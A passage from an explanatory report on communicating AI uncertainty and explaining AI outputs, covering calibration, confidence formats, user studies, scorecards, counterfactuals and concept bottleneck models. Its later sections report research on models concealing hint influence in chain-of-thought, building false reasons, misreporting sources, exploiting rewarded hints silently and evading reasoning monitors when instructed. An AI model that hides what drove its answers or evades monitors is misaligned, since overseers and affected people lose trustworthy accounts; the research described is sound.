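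A low ECE is weaker evidence than it looks. The result depends on how many bands the tester chooses (*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, 2026). On an easy test, a model that always states 98% confidence gets a low ECE because it is nearly always right (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026). According to *JUCAL* (2026), a developer can drive ECE to zero while discarding all the model's information about individual cases. If ChatGPT had given every problem the same 10.3%, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have shown which problem to try first.

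Many testers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. ChatGPT scored 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time about 0.093. But always saying 10% is the useless forecast from the previous paragraph, so when the event is rare, a good Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster is useful either. An assessor should ask for the table behind the score, with the number of cases in each band, and a separate table for each group the product will be used on. A credit model can overstate the risk for self-employed applicants, understate it for everyone else, and still look well calibrated overall.

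If a system ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, the probabilities are easy to correct. The most common method is temperature scaling, which adjusts the same temperature that engineers can set before softmax. The developer takes cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on, tries different temperatures, and keeps the one that makes the probabilities fit the outcomes best. In the bank's example, a temperature of 2 turned a 67% chance of repaying on time into 51%. That correction would be right if about half of such applicants had repaid on time.

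*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that this imposes calibration on a language model from outside. That needn't matter to an underwriter, but the bank should care how old the calibration is, because the correction fits only the kind of borrowers in the sample. If the town's factory closes, borrowers may no longer resemble that sample, and somebody has to fit the correction again. A single temperature also can't correct a model that errs in opposite directions for two groups. A company that rents a model without access to its scores can't use the method, but it can keep a lookup table and print "18%" whenever the model claims 70–79%. With only 17 cases in that band, though, one more success would have moved the figure to 24%.

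### Six ways to show the same doubt

Once the figures are sound, the developer has to choose a form, and readers tend to misread each form in its own way.

| Form | Example | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "9% risk of default" | Taking it as a percentage of something else |
| Natural frequency | "Of 59 people with this result, 9 are ill" | Taking an average for a personal risk |
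| Verbal scale | "Default is very unlikely" | Hearing something closer to 50–50 |
| Range | "Worth $280,000 to $320,000" | Treating the ends as hard limits |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots spread along a line of prices | Taking the dots for 20 real houses |
| Conformal set | "Will repay on time or fall behind" | Ruling out whatever is not on the list |

Percentages are short and exact, but they don't specify what they are percentages of. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most people chose the right answer, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. "9% default" can cause the same confusion, which a few extra words prevent: "Of 100 borrowers like this one, about 9 default within two years."

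That sentence uses a natural frequency, a count of people instead of a rate. Counts help most when a reader has to combine several rates. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a program detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and the program flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 healthy people. So about 9 of the 59 flagged people, or 15%, are ill. Of the 941 people without a flag, one is ill. Many readers who see only the percentages conclude that a flagged person is 90% likely to be ill.

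The same calculation in percentages looks like this:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

In experiments that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, students solved 16% of such problems when given percentages and 46% when given counts. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, both rates were lower, at about 4% and 24%. Counts clearly help, but if three quarters of readers still get the answer wrong, the developer should do the division and print the result. The developer should also use the same denominator throughout, since a hurried reader may take "1 in 12" for a bigger risk than "1 in 7".

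The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common the disease is, which a developer can't know for every clinic. The eye-screening tool caught 90% of serious cases and wrongly flagged 10% of people without serious disease. In a test group where 15% had serious disease, about 6 in 10 flags were right. If only 1% of the people a clinic screens have serious disease, the tool flags 9 people with it and 99 without it per 1,000, so fewer than 1 in 10 flags are right. Still writing "6 in 10" in patients' letters would frighten many people needlessly. The developer therefore has to supply the detection and false-alarm rates, the clinic has to supply the local frequency of the disease, and the software should calculate the figure for the letter.

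Even then, the count is an average over everyone the system flagged, as in the exam warning example from Kieser and colleagues. A developer can get closer to the individual case by giving separate counts for people who scored just above the threshold and people who scored far above it.

Fixed verbal scales assign each phrase a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for 90–100%, "likely" for 66–100%, "about as likely as not" for 33–66% and "unlikely" for 0–33%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale in 24 countries in a 2014 study. Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

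Phrases that express confidence are worse without a scale. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would see any difference between the three. If a product lets a language model choose its own hedges, how much readers rely on its answers will therefore vary more or less at random. It is safer to allow only three or four phrases and tie each to a tested number.

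Unlike a single figure, a range can show how much evidence there is. Nine successes in 87 problems are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 18%. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested numerical ranges with nearly 6,000 people and found that they lowered trust in a figure only slightly, which may reassure companies that fear a range will make them look unsure of their product. A range needs a label saying what it describes. The range for the average price of similar houses is far narrower than the range for the house being valued, and a buyer who confuses them will think the valuation is much more certain than it is.

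Quantile dotplots are good for quantities such as prices and waiting times. They show a forecast as, say, 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. If three dots in a forecast of a house's price fall below the loan amount, there is a 15% chance that the house won't cover the loan. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on house valuation in which dotplots made people slow down and think analytically. That is welcome when someone is deciding on a mortgage, but less so when a patient is waiting.

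Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Suppose the bank has 99 past loans with known outcomes. For each loan, it looks up the probability the model gave to the outcome that happened. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 20%. The set for a new applicant then includes every outcome to which the model gives at least 20%. The applicant with 67% for repaying on time, 24% for falling behind and 9% for default gets the set "on time or behind". If new applicants resemble the old ones, such sets will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

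In a 2024 randomised trial by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that were right equally often. One advantage of a conformal set is that it grows when the model is unsure, so a long set is a warning. But the applicant's set left out default, which had a 9% chance and is the outcome the bank most needs to know about. The 90% is also an average, which could be 95% for employees and 70% for the self-employed. When one outcome costs far more than the others, the bank should also show the probability of that outcome.

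### Why language models are harder

Unlike the credit model's 9%, which at least refers to an event, a language model's probabilities refer to the next token. As the Queens and New York City example showed, they can be divided between different wordings even when the fact isn't in doubt. Developers have found several ways to estimate the probability that a claim is true, but none is fully satisfactory.

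Developers with access to the token probabilities can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Steyvers and colleagues used this method for trivia questions. If the provider withholds the probabilities, the simplest option is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate*, a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

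The other option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would know that the model was guessing.

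When a model is asked the same question several times, consistent answers are weaker evidence that it is right than inconsistent answers are that it is guessing. When the same researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation required. Asking models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they tend to fail on the same questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that failures were correlated among six companies' models, although the size of the correlation depended heavily on how strictly he graded the answers.

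A single confidence figure is also a problem for long answers, because it has to cover every claim in the text. When Sánchez was writing his paper with help from Anthropic's Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of his results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same tone. This is a single incident, but "90% confident" at the bottom of that reply would not have helped anyone find the false statements.

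### Training that rewards guessing

Some of this overconfidence comes from how developers train and test their models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Its probabilities may still match how often it is right. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

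Kalai and colleagues compare the later stage to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess, and so should a model. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Human raters add to the incentive to guess because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

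Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so "I don't know" is the better response.

This reform is sensible, and it lets deployers state how serious mistakes are in their field. It is a little convenient for a company like OpenAI as an account of responsibility, though. Public tests do reward guessing, but nobody forces developers to reward it in training, and they are free to publish results under both kinds of scoring.

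### How well 2026 models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who picks at random among four options and honestly says "25%" gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one volunteer isn't much of a baseline.

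Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. That should worry deployers, because companies are tempted to use the small, cheap versions for thousands of routine cases.

Sánchez tested somewhat later models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. With irrelevant files mixed in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were correct. The gap was much smaller for Fable 5, at 94% confidence and 89% correct, but only 65% of the answers it gave with 80–89% confidence were correct. The sample is small, and the true gaps may be smaller because his grading program marked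 some correct answers as wrong.

On Khaitan's mathematics problems, a model from the same GPT-5.6 family had a gap of 51 points, rather than 17. Calibration evidently doesn't carry over from one task to another. A bank that knows a developer's published figure for general questions therefore still has little idea how far to trust the model's confidence about payslips.

Models are probably getting better at stating how sure they are. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models judge texts, the verdicts of newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models match their stated confidence better than those of older models. Models have also become better at answering hard factual questions without making things up. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test of this, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. On the current version,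 *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 on a scale from −100 to 100, and answers 79% of the questions correctly.

Those two figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, and that it declined or only partly answered about 9% of the questions. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, do far better, giving a wrong answer in 4% of such cases. But LFM3-1.7B comes third, at 8%, and it is a tiny model that presumably knows very little and declines most of the time. The net score takes off one point per mistake, which makes guessing worthwhile for any model that is more than 50% sure. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz, but a hospital would want a much higher one.

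### What readers make of it

A model can have useful information about its own reliability that its explanations don't convey to readers. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States, who each saw 40 questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then compared confidence within pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer in only 59–60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

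In a second experiment, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then kept only the responses where the phrase matched the model's internal probability. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This result was simulated from existing responses rather than tested in a finished product, and the questions were unusually hard for the models, which got only 50–63% of them right. People's overconfidence would probably look milder with current models. Still, the remedy is easy to implement, because a developer needs only two cut-off points and three phrases.

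Kim and colleagues studied how expressions of uncertainty affect people's decisions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For some of these people, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like".

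| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The impersonal version had no statistically significant effect. The first-person version had one, even though the researchers had placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time if the AI's answer carried a hedge and 44% if it didn't, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The hedges did little harm when the AI was right. Hedges that matched the system's actual reliability should work even better, but this experiment didn't test that.

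Even so, people without any AI did best, though the study's AI was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Developers may also have a commercial reason to leave hedges out, since people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system again than those who saw no hedges (2.9 compared with 3.25 on a five-point scale). A few of them suspected that the phrase was there to protect the company from blame. Kim and her co-authors, most of whom worked at Microsoft, advise regulators against blanket rules on hedging until there is more research. That is a fair reason not to prescribe particular words, but regulators could still require developers to test the words they choose.

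The company behind the lending assistant that prints "Income unstable. Confidence: high" could carry out such a test even without repayment records for refused applicants. It can run the assistant on a few hundred old files, have experienced underwriters judge from the same payslips whether the income was unstable, and count how often they agree with the assistant. If they agree with 96 of the 120 findings marked "high", the screen can read "Income unstable. In tests, underwriters agreed with 8 in 10 findings like this."

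## Giving reasons for an output

A line such as "In tests, underwriters agreed with 8 in 10 findings like this" helps the underwriter decide how far to trust the lending assistant, but the applicant still doesn't know why the bank refused her. Developers can provide reasons in several ways. Sometimes the reasons are the calculation itself, but if a separate program or a language model writes them, someone has to check that they reflect how the system produced the output.

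### A model short enough to read

The surest way to give true reasons is to use a model simple enough that anyone can work them out. The scorecard below is invented, but lenders have used similar ones for decades. The bank adds up the points and approves anyone with 30 or more.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1 for every full €100, up to 40 |
| Two years or more with the same employer | 10 |
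| Each missed payment in the past two years | −6 |
| Monthly payments on other debts | −1 for every full €100 |

Suppose an applicant earns €2,700 a month, has worked for the same company for five years, missed one payment last year and pays €400 a month on a car loan. She gets 27 + 10 − 6 − 4 = 27 points, so the bank refuses her. If the missed payment is a mistake in her credit file, she can see that correcting it would raise her score to 33. Nobody has to test whether this explanation is faithful, because the bank uses the same calculation to make its decision.

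Most of the work comes at the start, when someone has to choose the facts, set the points from past loans and decide where to round. The advantage shrinks as the card grows, and few people would check a form with 130 entries like the one behind COMPAS. A readable card can still be unfair. If it took off five points for certain postcodes, the bank would be penalising people for where they live, even though everyone could follow the sum.

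For tables of data like this one, the loss of accuracy seems small, as Rudin found with the electricity grid. In a larger comparison in 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven modern additive models and seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model works like a scorecard, except that the points for each fact come from a curve instead of being a fixed number. These curves can be hard to read, so the result doesn't prove that a four-line scorecard loses no accuracy.

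A bank can find out whether an opaque model is more accurate than a scorecard on its own loans by fitting both to the same records and testing them on later ones. If the opaque model is right one percentage point more often, it makes 100 fewer mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Managers can then consider whether avoiding those mistakes is worth losing explanations that anyone can check.

Scorecards don't suit photos, because a photo of an eye consists of millions of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor.

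### Dividing the credit among the inputs

If the bank keeps an opaque model, it can use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory in the 1950s. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, sets out the formula, which in plainer notation is:

credit for input i = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

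Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. In effect, the software reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each one is revealed.

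Suppose a model uses only income and debt to produce an approval score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.2 when neither input is known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone, and 0.8 with both.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two credits add up to 0.6, exactly the rise from 0.2 to 0.8. This exact match is a large part of the method's appeal. But the credits are averages, and they hide the fact that the inputs reinforce each other. Income adds 0.3 when it is the only input and 0.5 when debt is already included, which a reader couldn't work out from credits of 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt.

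The method also requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs require four values, but 20 require more than a million, so popular tools such as SHAP only estimate the credits. According to *Explainability is Not a Game*, it is unclear how accurate these estimates are, and even exact credits can rank an irrelevant input above the one that decided the result.

The starting value, 0.2 in this example, is an average over a group the developer chooses, and that choice can change whether a factor counts for or against the applicant. On the scorecard, the applicant's income earned her 27 points. If all applicants average 25 points for income, her income gets a credit of +2. If the developer compares her with approved applicants, who average 32, it gets −5. An American lender that picks its "principal reasons" from the most negative credits would list income only when comparing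 her with approved applicants. For a refusal letter, they seem the better comparison, because she wants to know why she isn't one of them.

She also can't tell from a credit of −5 what to do. Attribution is more useful to a developer or auditor checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray.

### What would have changed the result

"We would have approved you with €300 more income a month" is a counterfactual, the kind of statement that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. To find one, software starts with the applicant's file and looks for the nearest file that the model would approve:

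minimise the distance between her file and the changed file, provided that the model approves the changed file

The developer has to define "distance" so that €300 and a missed payment are comparable, usually by dividing each change by how much that fact varies among applicants. The developer also rules out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. The software has to run the model many times but doesn't need access to its internals, so counterfactuals are fairly easy to produce and the developer can keep most of the model secret.

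Our applicant was three points short. She would have passed with €300 more income, with €300 less in monthly debt payments, or without the missed payment. The definition of distance determines which of these changes the software finds first.

*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a stricter approach based on logic, which can list all the possibilities. A "why not" explanation is a smallest set of facts that could change the result if they were different. The applicant has three of these, each with a single fact. A "why" explanation is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the others are. Her income, her debts and the missed payment together form such a set, because with those fixed she can't get more than 27 points. Her job history played no part in the refusal, so the letter shouldn't give it as a reason. The logical reasoning is trivial for a scorecard but can take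 far too much computing for a complex model.

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays €300 more. She gains three points for income but loses ten for leaving her employer, so her score falls to 20 and the bank refuses her again. The letter should have added "if nothing else changes", and preferably warned her about changing jobs. The bank may also have raised the pass mark or replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

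With an opaque model, the search can also find quirks. It closely resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's output. It might show, for example, that the model would have approved a loan of €14,990 but not €15,000. That would be useful to the applicant, but it points to a fault in the model rather than a reason for refusing her.

Langenbucher and Bauer worried that a company can choose the most convenient counterfactual. The developer can limit this by setting the rule for choosing counterfactuals in advance. The rule could be to list, for every fact that counted against the applicant, the smallest change that would have been enough by itself to change the decision. Her letter would then contain three short lines, and an auditor could check that the software produced all of them.

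### Past cases and cited sources

A developer can also show similar past cases. The model turns each case into a list of numbers, and the software finds the earlier cases with the closest lists. A doctor using the eye-screening tool might see the five earlier photos most like the new one, along with the grades specialists gave them. Doctors already learn from cases, so they would need little training. But the developer has to store patients' photos, get permission to show them and keep the specialists' grades up to date.

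The five photos are only illustrations that the software chose afterwards, unless the model decides by comparing cases. They may resemble the new photo because the same lens caused the same glare. A bank also can't show an applicant other customers' files, and it knows the outcomes only for applicants it accepted.

For free text, the usual equivalent is a cited source. The software finds relevant documents, and the language model writes an answer with links to them. If the lending assistant prints "Income unstable", it could link to the March and April payslips, which show €2,900 and €1,700. The underwriter can check the payslips in a few seconds and may notice that the applicant took unpaid leave in April.

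A citation lets readers check whether a claim is true, but it doesn't establish that the source led the model to make the claim, and the source may not even support it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how models report sources that clash with positions they learned in training. In about 65% of cases, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models dismissed the source as misinformation in its written reasoning and then misreported it. GPT-4o more often misreported the source without mentioning any disagreement, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81% of cases. These models are no longer current, and payslips are less controversial than the sources that caused the most trouble. Still, a link at the end of a sentence is poor evidence that the sentence matches the source.

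The developer can make checking easier by displaying the exact passage next to the claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the passage appears in the document. Whether the passage supports the claim is a matter of judgement, so the developer should test this on a sample before release.

### Reasons a language model writes for itself

Language models can also generate reasons for their outputs, at almost no extra cost. Reasons that a user asks for after the answer are likely to misrepresent how the model produced it, as Debevoise warned. A reasoning model's intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, are better evidence of how it reached an answer because they affect what the model writes next. But these steps may omit whatever influenced the answer most.

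Researchers test this by planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did so with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then answered it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

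faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of them, the rate is 25%. Anthropic's researchers reported this rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, in the study that made this test well known. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

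Both models are old, and the percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young measured a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. His 12 models ranged from 40% to 90%. When he judged the same 10,276 influenced answers by a different method, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%. A developer that advertises "85% faithful reasoning" should therefore also publish the hints and the judging criteria.

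The type of hint also made a large difference. The models acknowledged 79% of the hints from a supposedly stolen answer key, 54% of those from the professor, and only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The last figure matters for appeals because, if the lending assistant reassesses an applicant with its earlier refusal in the file, it may repeat the refusal and write new reasons for it.

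The final answer is much less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. An underwriter who sees only the assistant's recommendation would miss most of this information. The company that builds the assistant can't always recover it either, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning.

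Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it could answer without help. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. All the models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it, frequently without mentioning the hint. The rate of choosing it without mentioning the hint exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 points for GPT-5.5. Some of that gap may be due to the summaries, which can omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

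The complex hint required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. That gives 23 + 3 = 26 and a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. With such hints, silent following fell almost to the baseline for most models, and to 5 points above it for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but nearly always wrote out the calculation.

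The likely explanation is that a model that can't do a calculation in one step has to write it down, where a reader can see it. This helps people who monitor AI systems for dangerous plans, which tend to be complicated. It helps loan applicants less. A foreign-sounding name, a postcode or a note that another bank refused them can influence a recommendation without any calculation the model needs to write down, so the written reasons may be least reliable about these factors.

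However, models don't hide everything they could. When Dhoot and colleagues tried five types of puzzle as hints, silent following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and puzzle type, even where the model could solve the puzzle without writing anything down. They suspect that training has made models habitually write out the steps. Further training could weaken that habit. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when testers instruct models of this class to evade the monitors that read their reasoning, the models can do so, probably mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

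Dhoot and colleagues also tested how training affects concealment by comparing four versions of the open model OLMo-3 from successive stages. After the model had learned from example answers, it failed to acknowledge 43% of the hints it followed. It often noted that the hint contradicted its own calculation, then openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, the figure rose to 57%. The model followed fewer hints, but when it followed one, it tended to construct a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. The pattern may not hold outside this model family. If it does, training models to give answers people prefer could also make their false reasons more convincing.

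One weakness of the test is that a model may switch to the hinted option by luck. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for more faithful reasoning, therefore uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Another weakness is that most tests hint only at wrong answers, which may overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

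The company behind the lending assistant can run a similar test on its own product. It could take 500 old files, add a line saying that another bank has refused the applicant, and compare the recommendations with and without the line. It should also run the unchanged files twice to see how many recommendations change by chance. Suppose the line turns 60 approvals into refusals, compared with 5 by chance, and the other bank appears in the written reasons for only 15 of the 60. In most of those cases, underwriters would be reading reasons that omit the decisive fact. The company could remove such lines before the file reaches the model, which would be more dependable than instructing the model to report their influence.

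### Systems built to explain themselves

Some developers try to combine the accuracy of an opaque model with something close to the readability of a scorecard. A concept bottleneck model first estimates which human-readable concepts are present, such as "red beak" or "irregular border", and then uses those concepts to produce its output.

People used to choose the concepts in advance, and some choices were poor. For photos of skin lesions, language models suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from the opaque model instead. A second network separates the model's internal activity into recurring patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4.1 compares ten images that trigger it strongly with ten that don't, and proposes a name. GPT-4.1 then labels whether each concept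 is present in up to about 1,000 images. The researchers use these labels to train a layer that detects the concepts. They then train a final layer that multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results, much like the loan scorecard.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 skin-lesion concepts and $424 for the 2,648 concepts in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. In the results below, an average of about five concepts account for at least 95% of each class's score.

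| Task | Original model | With about five concepts | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 kinds of everyday image | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |

Earlier concept models lost more accuracy with equally short explanations, but this method's loss on skin lesions still means 66 more mistakes per 1,000 photos. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, which announced the method in March 2026, suggests that it could help people decide when to trust a model in health care. The lost accuracy would be worthwhile only if doctors caught more than 66 mistakes per 1,000 photos by reading the concepts, and the paper doesn't test this with doctors.

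In one of its examples, the system wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist who saw no such nests in the photo would have good grounds to overrule the system, and clearer ones than a heat map of influential pixels would give her.

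The final layer is readable, but the part that detects the concepts is still opaque. Given two photos of skin lesions, one that GPT-4.1 labelled as having a concept and one that it labelled as lacking it, the system ranks them correctly about 81% of the time on average, and 67% for the worst tenth of concepts. No dermatologist checked those labels.

A concept's score can also carry information unrelated to its name, a problem known as leakage. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated it by replacing the concepts in an earlier bird classifier with random words. The classifier stayed nearly as accurate as the opaque model while using only one or two of these words per prediction, so its explanations had been worthless. Their own method reduces leakage by limiting the number of concepts but doesn't eliminate it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that ordinary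 training has no mechanism to keep unrelated information out, and proposes a penalty for it. Anyone buying such a system should ask how accurate it is with random words in place of the concepts, because the names mean very little if accuracy stays about the same.

A hospital may also want explanations in its own vocabulary. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a 2026 system that combines concepts discovered inside a model with concepts people define beforehand.

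The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT applied the idea to driving. Their CW-Net, described in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, sits in the middle of the software that plans the car's path. It translates the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner has to use to choose a path. A display shows these concepts to the safety driver as the car moves. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

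In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), the Motional engineer who helped lead the work puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. That is much smaller than the losses on photos, although the figures measure different things. Few hospitals could collect 130 million labelled examples. The team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which gave CW-Net more to explain.

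During testing, a self-driving car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The display that explained the car's actions showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. The driver became more cautious after the display showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. In larger online simulations, the explanations also helped people without special training predict what the car would do.

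The cone case shows that an explanation can be faithful without being true. "Approaching stopped vehicle" correctly identified what made the car brake, but there was no stopped vehicle. The explanation was useful to a safety driver who could see the empty road and to an engineer who could repair the planner, but a passenger looking at a phone might have believed it.

### Matching the method to the reader

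*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists six questions an explanation can answer: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else. None of the methods answers them all, so a bank with an opaque model might use attribution to look for faults, put counterfactuals in its letters and show underwriters links to payslips.

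| Method | Question | Reader and purpose | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
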